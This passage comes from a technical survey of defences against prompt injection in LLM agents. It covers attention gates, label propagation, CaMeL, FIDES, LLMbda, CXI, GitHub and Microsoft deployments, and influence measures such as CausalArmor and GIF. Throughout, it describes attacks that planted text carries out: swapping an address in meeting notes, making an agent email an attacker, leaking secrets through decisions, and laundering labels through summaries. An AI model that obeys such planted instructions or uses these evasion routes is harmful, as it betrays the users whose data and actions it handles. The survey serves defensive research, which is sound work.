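where $\gamma$ is the head's own table of learned numbers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate is $\sigma(\gamma)$, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each head has $3\times3=9$ gates, and Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, for a total of

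$$80\times64\times9=46{,}080$$

Training changes only these numbers. It uses SecAlign's method, but SecAlign itself trains 349 million numbers for the same model.

Only the ratio between a head's gates matters, so gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for the page have the same effect as gates of 0.5 and 0.05. A head can therefore also favour the page by lowering its gate for trusted text. All the gates start at about 0.73, so before training they cancel out and the model behaves as it did without them.

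GPT-OSS-20B needs one more column in each table because its heads have an attention sink, an extra softmax entry that carries no content and can take attention weight when no token is relevant. Without a separate gate for the sink, lowering the gates for every real token would push weight onto it. The extra column brings this model's total to 18,432 gates.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether heads need separate gates by giving every head of GPT-OSS-20B the same untrained gate. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks against the original model succeeded about 24% of the time. A shared gate with a ratio of about 0.24 between untrusted and trusted text lowered this to 11.1%. A ratio of about 0.095, close to the gate in the worked example, lowered it to 1.5%, but the agent then completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With separately learned gates, the agent completed 59.6% of them, and attacks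 succeeded 1.1% of the time. At a ratio of 0.036, the shared gate stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed only 22.6% of its tasks.

This is evidence against strong suppression in every head, but it doesn't directly test Provenance-Aware Transformers, which retrains the whole model around its shared table. The tests with fixed attacks also provide little evidence of how hard the gates are to overcome.

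### Heads that turn towards the page

To see what the gates had learned, Shilov and colleagues calculated a number for each head:

$$\Delta=\log\sigma(\gamma_{T,T})-\log\sigma(\gamma_{T,U})$$

The first term is for a trusted token attending to trusted text, and the second is for a trusted token attending to untrusted text. A positive $\Delta$ means that the head has shifted attention away from the untrusted text. If the head's gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, $\Delta$ is about 2.3.

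Most heads had a positive value in both models, but a minority had come to attend more to the untrusted text. In Llama, the largest changes were in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80, with little change before layer 10. In GPT-OSS, the changes were spread more evenly across layers. Shilov and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-OSS has fewer layers and alternates between local and full attention, but the gates alone are not enough to confirm that explanation.

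The defence against injections makes some heads attend more to the injected text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model notice attacks. They gave GPT-OSS emails containing planted instructions and asked it to summarise the emails and flag any injection. They then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time.

| Gates in use | Sent the attacker's email | Reported the injection |
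|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only in heads that turn away | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only in heads that turn towards | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Using only the gates that make attention heads attend more to the untrusted text raised the share of reported injections to 28.20%. This supports the explanation, though the gates were trained together and may function differently when used separately.

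With all the gates in use, the model obeyed fewer injections, but the rate at which it reported them also fell, from 11.03% to 3.11%. A user would therefore be less likely to learn that someone had tampered with their email. This could be a serious loss for a company that relies on such reports to find and remove attacks.

The version that kept only the gates turning towards the text reported far more injections than the others and sent the attacker's email about as rarely. We can't tell from this test whether it would resist harder attacks, because even the undefended model sent the email less than 1% of the time.

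Like hard masks, these gates don't work on the recurrent layers of hybrid models, which would need a different kind of gate.

### What label should generated text get?

An agent's own words become part of its input as soon as it writes them. Provenance-Aware Transformers always labels these words ring 1, and Heads of Security always labels them trusted, regardless of what the agent was reading when it wrote them.

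Suppose the agent summarises the basketball page and includes the planted sentence in its summary. The bias reduced the sentence's weight on the page, where it was labelled untrusted, but the copy in the summary has the label of the model's own output, so later tokens can attend to it without that penalty. The same thing can happen within one answer if a model quotes the page in its written reasoning before it acts.

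Denning's rule would make the summary untrusted, because the agent computed it partly from untrusted text. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls the loss of such a label semantic laundering. If $\mathcal{T}(t)$ is the set of security labels on a text $t$ and $\phi$ is a summary, paraphrase or translation by a language model, laundering occurs when

$$\mathcal{T}(\phi(t))\subset\mathcal{T}(t)$$

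although the meaning survives. In its example, a sentence about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes "Improved login security" after two paraphrases. A system that looks for the project's name would then drop the confidentiality label.

Searching for copied words therefore isn't enough. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Wen (2026) argues that taint in an agent also has to follow changes of wording, influence on decisions, and information that the agent stores in memory and uses in a later session. If a planted sentence makes the agent write "yes" instead of "no", the answer depends on the page's text without containing any of it.

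The two designs leave this gap in enforcement, and it is unclear how much it matters in practice. AgentDojo tasks often take several steps, so the model repeatedly reads its own output, yet fixed attacks on Heads of Security rarely succeeded there. An adaptive attacker might do better with an injection designed so that the model quotes it first and obeys it later.

The obvious repair, labeling all generated text as untrusted, would backfire in Provenance-Aware Transformers by letting the answer attend to the page without restriction. The initial bias table puts no penalty on untrusted tokens that attend to other untrusted tokens, because Zhang and colleagues expected only external text to have that label.

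The same label controls which text a token may draw on and indicates how far the result should be trusted later. These two uses can conflict. When an agent writes a summary, the tokens it writes need the restrictions of trusted tokens, but the finished summary should count as untrusted. A design could use separate labels for the two purposes, or the application could relabel the summary at the end of the turn. With relabelling, a strong bias against untrusted text would make it hard for the agent to use its own summary.

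ASIDE originally treated the model's responses as data. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, they compared this choice with rotating only external text. Rotating responses as well lowered utility on SEP from 62.5% to 36.7% in a version that trained a small adapter, but only from 89.6% to 86.9% in a fully retrained version. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the training method. Neither version could use tools reliably.

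*Isotope*, a small open-source project, labels each generated token with estimates of how much each source contributed to the position that produced it. The token starts with those shares when the model reads it again, so text copied from an untrusted page can keep most of its untrusted share. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed nine of ten harmless tasks with shares and two with a yes-or-no taint, which marked nearly everything after the page as untrusted. The test was very small, and no one has proved that the estimated shares are accurate.

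Labels can also disappear outside the model, when an application summarizes a long conversation to shorten it. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that in coding agents that flattened messages into plain text, summaries made planted text look like user instructions 87–100% of the time. This never happened in agents that kept each message's role in a separate field.

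## Keeping labels outside the model

The designs described so far pass the label to the model and rely on the model to act on it. Many security engineers would keep the label out of the model. They treat the model as a black box that turns one text into another, store the labels in the ordinary software around it, and have that software decide which tool calls to run.

A planted sentence can trigger an email only by leading the model to generate a request for one, which ordinary code then allows or blocks. That code works the same way however persuasive the sentence is. It also doesn't need the model's weights, so developers can use it with a model they access through an API and keep it when they switch models.

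Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, add that when a model makes a security decision by reading a conversation, anyone who can write in that conversation can influence the decision. They tested a prompt that tells an agent to check the sender's identity and get consent whenever it receives a request for someone's personal information. The attacks that the prompt's designers had anticipated extracted 1.9–3.0% of the private items. Shim and colleagues had the attacker invite the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent didn't recognise this as a request for information, so it never started the checks. This and two similar attacks extracted 43.8–75.6% of the items.

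Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, runs in software outside the conversation and intercepts every write and share. It cut leaks to at most 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still asks a language model whether a message reveals a protected record, but it does so in a separate call that the attacker can't prevent. None of these attacks used prompt injection, which they left out of scope, but their argument applies to it equally well.

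### One label for the whole context

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps: label all the data an agent takes in, carry the labels over to whatever the agent derives from it, and check them before each tool call.

The second step is difficult because nobody can yet say exactly which parts of its context a model used. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore apply Denning's rule to the model call as a whole. If the context contains messages with labels $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the output gets the label

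$$\ell_{\text{out}}=\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell_n$$

where $\sqcup$ is the least upper bound that Denning wrote as $\oplus$. One untrusted message makes the whole output untrusted. The rule assumes nothing about attention or training, only that everything the model reads has a correct label.

A secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read something, and combining two labels leaves only the people in both sets. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. The rule prevents the agent from leaking the figures, but it also blocks a reply that only thanks Marco for writing.

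Suppose the user asks the agent to read a basketball page, put the next game in the calendar and text a friend about it. Once the agent has read the page, its text stays in the context because each new call to the model includes the conversation so far. Everything the agent produces from then on is labeled untrusted, a problem called label creep. If the calendar and messaging tools accept only trusted calls, the agent can't finish the task even though the page is harmless.

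Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affected an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. With the checks on, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking suite and from 93.3% to 20% in the suite based on the messaging app Slack. Completion didn't fall in the travel suite, because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaked. Some researchers try to narrow the label by estimating which messages influenced the output, but most designs avoid label creep by controlling what the model reads.

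### A planner that never reads the page

The rule taints a model call only if its context includes untrusted text. In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models so that the one choosing tools never reads such text. As Willison (2025) recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can use that name to have the software display the answer without reading it itself.

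The page can't influence the privileged model's choice of tools, because its text never enters that model's context. This provides the same separation as an exact attention mask without changing the transformer.

However, the pattern protects the plan but not the values the plan uses. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, published in 2025, adds labels to the pattern to address this.

### Sending Bob his document

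Willison repeats the CaMeL researchers' example of the flaw in the plain dual-model pattern. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and the agent sends the document to the attacker.

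In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. It has only the user's request to work from. For this request, the program might be:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
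```

A custom Python interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. After the first line runs, the tags on `notes` record that it came from a file other people can edit.

On the next two lines, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an address. The program can require the second answer to be formatted as an email address, which would rule out a paragraph of instructions but not the attacker's address. The interpreter records that both answers derive from the notes, so both are untrusted. The fourth line fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.

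Before the interpreter runs the last line, it checks the policy for sending email. In Willison's simplified version, the recipient must be trusted. If the address is already trusted under the user's policies, the system sends the email. Otherwise, it asks the user for approval, giving them a chance to notice that the address isn't Bob's.

The interpreter can't distinguish the right address from the wrong one, since both would come from the same notes with the same tags. Bob's real address triggers the same question if the policies don't recognise it. The CaMeL researchers acknowledge that people asked many such questions may start approving everything, and that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

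The attacker could also change the name of the document instead of Bob's address. A check on permitted readers would stop the agent from sending Bob a file he isn't allowed to read, but the agent could still send him the wrong file if he is allowed to read it.

### FIDES hides values in variables

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any results. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses a tool, receives the result and then chooses the next tool. FIDES edits the results before the model reads them.

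FIDES checks whether showing the model each field in a result would raise the label of the context. If it would, FIDES stores the value and gives the model a variable name instead. Otherwise, the model gets the field in full. For example, the model might receive an email's date as plain text but only the name `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the message.

The model can use that name in later calls. If the user wants the latest emails forwarded to a colleague, the model calls the messaging tool with the variable as the message, and the software fills in the text. Only the message is untrusted, because the model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context. A policy can allow an untrusted message while still requiring a trusted tool choice and recipient.

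Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains. It can inspect the variable, which taints the context, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in a new variable. The planner can also restrict the answer's type. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can do this as follows:

1. Read the emails into variables.
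2. Ask the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allow only yes or no as an answer.
3. Inspect that answer.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

After step 3 the context contains only one bit of untrusted data. FIDES records the type as part of the label, so the answer is labeled "untrusted, yes-or-no" instead of "untrusted". A policy can accept that label for the calendar tool and refuse "untrusted, any text". An answer chosen from eight options would carry three bits. Restricting the answer's type is a form of endorsement that limits how much an attacker can communicate. The answer can still be false, so a planted sentence could still produce a meeting nobody requested.

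### What the two systems achieve on AgentDojo

The table gives Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. The first four figures in each row are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last is the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test.

| Agent | Label checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
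| Ordinary | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

With the checks on, neither agent allowed an injection, so the security came from the checks. Hiding values in variables recovered some of the lost utility. Average utility across the four suites was 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 50% for FIDES with checks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that made better use of the variables, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

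The zeros depend on two choices. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fit the benchmark's attacks more closely than a developer could arrange in advance. They also corrected AgentDojo's scoring, which still counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on. The correction excluded, among other cases, attacks that changed the text of a message without changing which tools the agent called. FIDES doesn't promise to stop such attacks, but the user may still care about them.

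Garby and colleagues independently tested CaMeL on the banking suite, running each of 16 tasks three times. With policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of them using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5, but it completed only 37.5% with either model when the checks were on. The confidence intervals extend more than 20 points in each direction. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

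Attacks on CaMeL succeeded in five of the 622 completed runs without checks and in none of the 588 with them. Isolating the planner had therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest but cut utility by about half. But these attacks were easy for an isolated planner to resist, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never have included. An attack that only changed the account number in a payment the user requested would test the checks much harder.

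Two of the five successes came from a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and ran the matching tool. It wrote the loop without reading the file, but the loop gave control to the file's author. In return-oriented programming, the attacker's data similarly determines the order in which trusted code runs.

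### Secrets that leak through decisions

Costa and colleagues don't claim noninterference for their label tracking. They prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent and let $g$ be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Let $d_1=_L d_2$ mean that two sets of stored data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires

$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1)=_L g(d_2)$$

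The definition requires the public results to stay the same if we repeat the same tool calls with different secrets. It doesn't cover cases where different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls.

Suppose an agent posts the word "received" in one public channel if the user's bank balance is above $10,000, and in another if it isn't. Each path posts a fixed word, so each satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who can read both channels learns whether the balance is above $10,000. Thirty such decisions could distinguish about a billion balances. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, which used a leak of this kind, the attacker asked an agent to clean up a page that mixed real and invented private records, and could identify the real ones because the agent refused to delete them.

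Garby and colleagues object that FIDES ignores this kind of flow. In an agent, data and decisions are nearly interchangeable, so an attacker can use decisions to leak data efficiently. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because full noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent read a secret. They point out that practical systems such as TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

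The objection mainly concerns secrets. For prompt injection, FIDES does track one important kind of decision, because a tool call takes the label of the context in which the model proposed it. If text on an untrusted page leads the planner to propose sending an email, that call is labeled untrusted, and a policy can refuse it. But the policy has no call to check when the text keeps the planner from sending an email the user wanted.

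### Noninterference for a whole agent

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to cover flows through decisions as well. It applies the same label tracking to prompts, conversations and code written by the model. Each conversation has a label, and any code the model writes in it runs with that label. A program can also copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can build a quarantined model in a few lines. The interpreter stops any branch of the program that depends on a secret from adding messages to a public conversation, which closes the gap in Fenton's example.

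Their theorem has to allow for a model that samples its words at random and for runs that never finish. Take two starting points that look the same to some observer, such as two prompts that differ only in the web page. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of each final result, as far as the observer can distinguish them. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities $\omega$, adding up to at most one, with

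$$\mu\le\omega \quad\text{and}\quad \nu\le\omega$$

for every result. If both agents always finish, $\mu$ and $\nu$ each add up to one and must be equal, which is exact noninterference. Otherwise, they can differ only as far as unfinished runs allow:

$$\tfrac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)\big)$$

Here $q$ ranges over the results and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that a run doesn't finish, either because it loops forever or because a label check stops it. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one page and 4% with the other, the left-hand side is at most 3%. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an agent that the checks often stop.

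The theorem covers every program in the language, even if an attacker controls the model completely. Garby and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem describes the actual interpreter code that runs the agent.

CaMeL has no such theorem, and Garby and colleagues found that its tracking doesn't cover the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter that calls the planner again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Their own agent first tests its program in a simulated environment, where error messages contain no real data, and then runs it in the real one.

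The integrity guarantee applies in full only to programs that never endorse untrusted data. Some banking tasks need endorsement because the user asks the agent to pay a bill based on the contents of a file. Without endorsement, one model completed 62.5% of tasks instead of 75%. Both successful attacks on the agent replaced the contents of such a file with a malicious payment request, which the agent endorsed. Garby and colleagues prove, however, that endorsement never weakens the protection of secrets.

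### Comparing an agent with one that can't be fooled

Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that noninterference is the wrong test for many useful agents. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her availability to anyone who emails to request a meeting. An outsider's email then leads the agent to reveal private information, as Alice intended. A policy could permit this, but someone would have to write one for every task.

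Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. A leak occurs when an attacker sends the same content in two runs with different secrets and receives different responses. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart this way, they could also do so through the reference agent, perhaps with a different email. If a planted instruction makes Alice's assistant reveal her calendar, the assistant still meets this standard, because an honest meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal it too. If the assistant also adds a password-reset code, it fails the standard, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

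The paper applies this definition to 25 small example agents, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every proof. Its main result, the fence theorem, covers systems that permanently remove every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. Such an agent is relatively secure whatever its plan, provided that each injection is a single tool call and the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection.

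A fence makes label creep a policy by permanently disabling the dangerous tools after one untrusted read. The timing matters because if an agent reads an email and then a secret while it still has its messaging tool, an instruction planted in the email can make the agent use that tool before it is disabled.

Dongol also examines user approval. If Alice approves "send an email" without specifying its contents, an injected call can use up her approval by sending a different message first. If she approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text, because the message then goes out one step early.

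Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker guess a secret number and answers only "right" or "wrong". The attacker can then tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole number at once therefore counts as relatively secure, even though it saves the attacker all the guessing. Dongol gives this example and defines a stricter version for such cases. The framework also doesn't cover attacks that cause an unwanted action without revealing anything, such as an injection that deletes a file.

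### Authority for each part of an action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with unwanted actions by checking each part of a tool call separately. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed software test, which an attacker can influence. The agent should be able to use the log to find out which file to repair, but nothing in the log should be able to make it choose a database tool, mark a change as approved or write to a live system a second time.

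The system, CXI, applies one rule to every protected field of a call:

$$W\not\to X \quad\text{unless}\quad W\to D\to X$$

$W$ is text an attacker could have written, $X$ is the protected field, and $D$ is a value that trusted code has checked and released only for that field. For example, a file path taken from the log can fill the "file to edit" field but can't become part of a command.

Some fields contain executable content, such as a patch to a program. A patch may have to depend on an untrusted bug report, so CXI requires separate authorisation for the exact change the patch would make. CXI also requires authorisation for the call itself and any retries, because checking only the arguments would miss untrusted data's influence on whether the call happens. Each authorisation applies to one exact description of an action, so an attacker can't reuse it for another.

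CXI lets an agent quote untrusted text in a comment, but any later agent that reads the copy must still treat it as untrusted. Provenance-Aware Transformers and Heads of Security lack this protection because they give text a more trusted label when the agent copies it.

In 400 trials with a coding agent, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. CXI ensures only that the action that runs is the authorised one. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that an authorised patch is good, or that the checkers approve only harmless changes.

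### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can supply a wrong value for a field that the policy allows untrusted data to fill. Examples include the payment file that fooled Garby and colleagues' agent, and the time and participants that FIDES copies into a calendar event. Type checks limit the form of such a value, and user approval helps only if the user notices the mistake.

An attacker can also mislead the person who reads the agent's output. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. An email could also make the model return a false one. No tool call breaks a rule in either case, but the user may act on what they read.

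The labels can also be wrong, because whoever or whatever assigns them can make mistakes. In some systems, another model assigns them. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of a classifier that assigns one message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential business information and another a 0.25 probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the system treats both as harmless. Yet the probability that at least one contains confidential information is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they aren't.

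Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this risk over the agent's whole run and block an action if the limit is too high. Their calculation assumes that attackers can't change how often the classifier fails. That is reasonable when the classifier's input comes from trusted sources, but less so when an attacker writes it.

### Products in 2026

Microsoft and GitHub had begun to ship these designs by mid-2026, mostly as experimental features. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, the software hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. It treats any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, which leaves a gap in the protection. If the developer turns hiding off, one untrusted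 item taints the rest of the run.

Microsoft and GitHub also added experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. GitHub's tool server can label files and issues from public repositories "public, untrusted" and those from private repositories "private, trusted". About a year earlier, researchers had demonstrated an attack in which a stranger posted an issue in a public repository asking the agent to copy private information into a comment. With the checks on, an agent that has read both the issue and the private repository can't post publicly. As of June, the checks covered only selected tools from GitHub's server.

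GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically in a repository, removes untrusted text before the agent can read it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the system ranks content by trust. Code merged into the main branch ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners and collaborators, then other contributors, then strangers. A maintainer sets the minimum level, and GitHub removes anything below it and logs the removal. Maintainers can endorse a stranger's comment by adding a label or, if they enable the option, a thumbs-up.

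This prevents label creep, but an agent that sorts new bug reports has to accept a lower minimum, because strangers write many of them. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as approved. The system also tracked private data but did not yet prevent leaks between repositories. Other safeguards limit the damage. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), agents in these workflows don't receive secrets, and the system holds back and checks everything they try to write.

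### Four places to put the label

The four approaches differ in where they put the label and in how much of the untrusted text an agent can still use.

| Approach | What carries the label | What enforces it | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | A list of blocked pairs of positions | The attention calculation in every layer | The content of untrusted text can't change protected outputs | Protected outputs can't use the text at all |
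| Label in token vectors (ISE, ASIDE, AIR) | An added vector or a rotation | Only the model's trained behaviour | None | Retraining, with mostly small losses in ordinary use |
| Attention bias (Provenance-Aware Transformers, Heads of Security) | A number added to attention scores | The softmax, together with training | None shown at the strengths tested; a strong enough bias could cap attention weight | Less use of untrusted text, and in one test fewer reports of injections |
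| Software outside the model (CaMeL, FIDES, LLMbda, CXI) | Tags on messages and values | An interpreter or policy engine, before each tool call | No checked call breaks the policy, if the labels are right; LLMbda adds noninterference for programs without endorsement | Many tasks in which untrusted text must decide the action, and the user's time for approvals |

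## Measuring how much an input influenced an output

Software that keeps labels outside the model has to assume that everything in the context influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through a language model an open problem, and suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. On this view, software can work out afterwards which inputs mattered and label the output accordingly, even though the model can't carry a label through its own computation. If the basketball page had no influence on a calendar entry, the entry needn't count as untrusted.

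Any estimate of how much an input influenced an output will sometimes be wrong. If a system uses the estimate only to decide which text to hide before running the model again, a mistake makes the agent less useful. If the system keeps the original output and uses the estimate to relabel it, a mistake can let an attack through.

### Removing documents and running the model again

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns a trusted source that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. Denning's rule makes the answer untrusted because one of the inputs was untrusted, although the trusted source alone would support it.

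Their algorithm checks how well the model predicts the same answer without the untrusted documents. Let $x$ be the prompt, $C$ the full set of documents, $C'$ the set without the untrusted ones, and $y$ the answer. The untrusted label is unnecessary if

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,C')-\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,C)\le\lambda$$

where PPL is perplexity and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer sets. With $\lambda=0.2$, a rise in perplexity from 1.2 to 1.3 passes and a rise to 3 fails.

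If the test passes, the system runs the model again on $C'$ alone and returns the new answer with the trusted label. The label is safe because the second run's input excludes the untrusted text. A planted sentence therefore can't alter the answer, even if the perplexity test misjudged the sentence's influence. An attacker can still deny the user a trusted answer by adding distracting material that makes the test fail.

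In the hardest test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving 16,384 possible combinations. Llama 2 found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. On 647 questions about news articles where a better label was possible, the 7-billion-parameter model found it 57% of the time. In 23% of the cases where it dropped a label, it had dropped a document the answer needed, so the second answer could be worse. In 20 agent conversations with an unnecessary untrusted label, the algorithm removed the label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking the models which documents they had used removed it in only 9 and 16. The results depended heavily on $\lambda$, and the best value differed between datasets.

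The method doesn't help when an agent needs the untrusted text. A summary of the basketball page, for example, fails the test and stays untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if a developer knows in advance that an output must be trusted, the system can leave out the untrusted documents from the start. The search is most useful when nobody yet knows how the output will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward.

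*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to every step of an agent. A screener picks out the parts of the history that matter for the next step, and the system combines their labels. Before the model proposes a tool call, the system hides everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one. If the policy forbids a call with the combined label, the system asks the user whether to allow it. A screener that misses something relevant leaves the model short of information, and one that includes too much causes needless questions, but neither mistake mislabels the call. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and lost about 2% of utility under attack.

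### Removing one passage at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence only when an agent proposes a sensitive action. For an action $Y$ and a part $X$ of the context $C$, the influence is

$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Suppose the agent proposes an email with probability 0.9. That probability would fall to 0.009 without the web page but stay at 0.9 without the user's request. The page's influence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the request's is zero. CausalArmor treats this pattern as a sign of an attack. It has another model rewrite the page to remove the instructions in it, deletes the reasoning the agent produced after reading the page, and lets the agent choose again.

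The developer sets how far the page must outweigh the request before the system rewrites the page. The settings range from never rewriting anything to rewriting every page. Kim and colleagues prove that an attack has at most a small chance of succeeding, but their proof assumes that the rewritten page supports the user's action more than the attacker's.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss the influence of repeated text. If an attacker plants the same sentence in two search results, removing either copy leaves the other, so both may appear to have no influence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for interchangeable copies in *Sightline*. When they added two copies of a value to the prompt, the AUROC of single removal fell from 93–97% to 54–69%. AUROC is the chance that a true influence scores above a false one, and guessing would score 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues' algorithm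 avoids this problem when the copies share a label, because it removes all documents with that label together.

### Geometric Information Flow

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) changes a passage slightly instead of deleting it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, ask how much a small random change to the passage's embeddings would reveal itself in the model's next-token probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

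1. Add random noise $u$ to the embeddings, with variance $\tau$ in each coordinate.
2. Multiply by the Jacobian $J$, a matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the embeddings into the resulting change in the model's final hidden state.
3. Convert that into a change in the next-token probabilities $p$. The output matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into a score for each token, and the Fisher matrix $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ measures how much a change in the scores alters the probabilities.

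Together these steps give a matrix $A=F^{1/2}WJ$. GIF then treats the model as a noisy communication line that carries $u$ and outputs $Au+n$, where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise. The score is the information such a line transmits:

$$\mathrm{GIF}=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\big(I+\tau AA^{\top}\big)=\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2\!\big(1+\tau s_i^2\big)$$

Each singular value $s_i$ of $A$ is the factor by which $A$ scales the noise in one independent direction. With singular values of 3 and 0.1, and $\tau=1$, the score is $\tfrac12\log_2 10+\tfrac12\log_2 1.01$, or about 1.67 bits. The first direction contributes about 1.66 bits and the second less than 0.01.

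Computing $J$ in full takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the hidden state, and the hidden states of the models tested have thousands of coordinates. The software therefore uses random probes to estimate $\sum_i s_i^2$, which gives an upper limit on the score. In the example, this limit is 6.5 bits, nearly four times the score. With $\tau=0.01$, the limit is 0.065 bits and the score is 0.062 bits.

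In one example, a hiring agent has instructions to recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. An applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript and contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of \$200,000. The agent obeys, and GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the remaining text.

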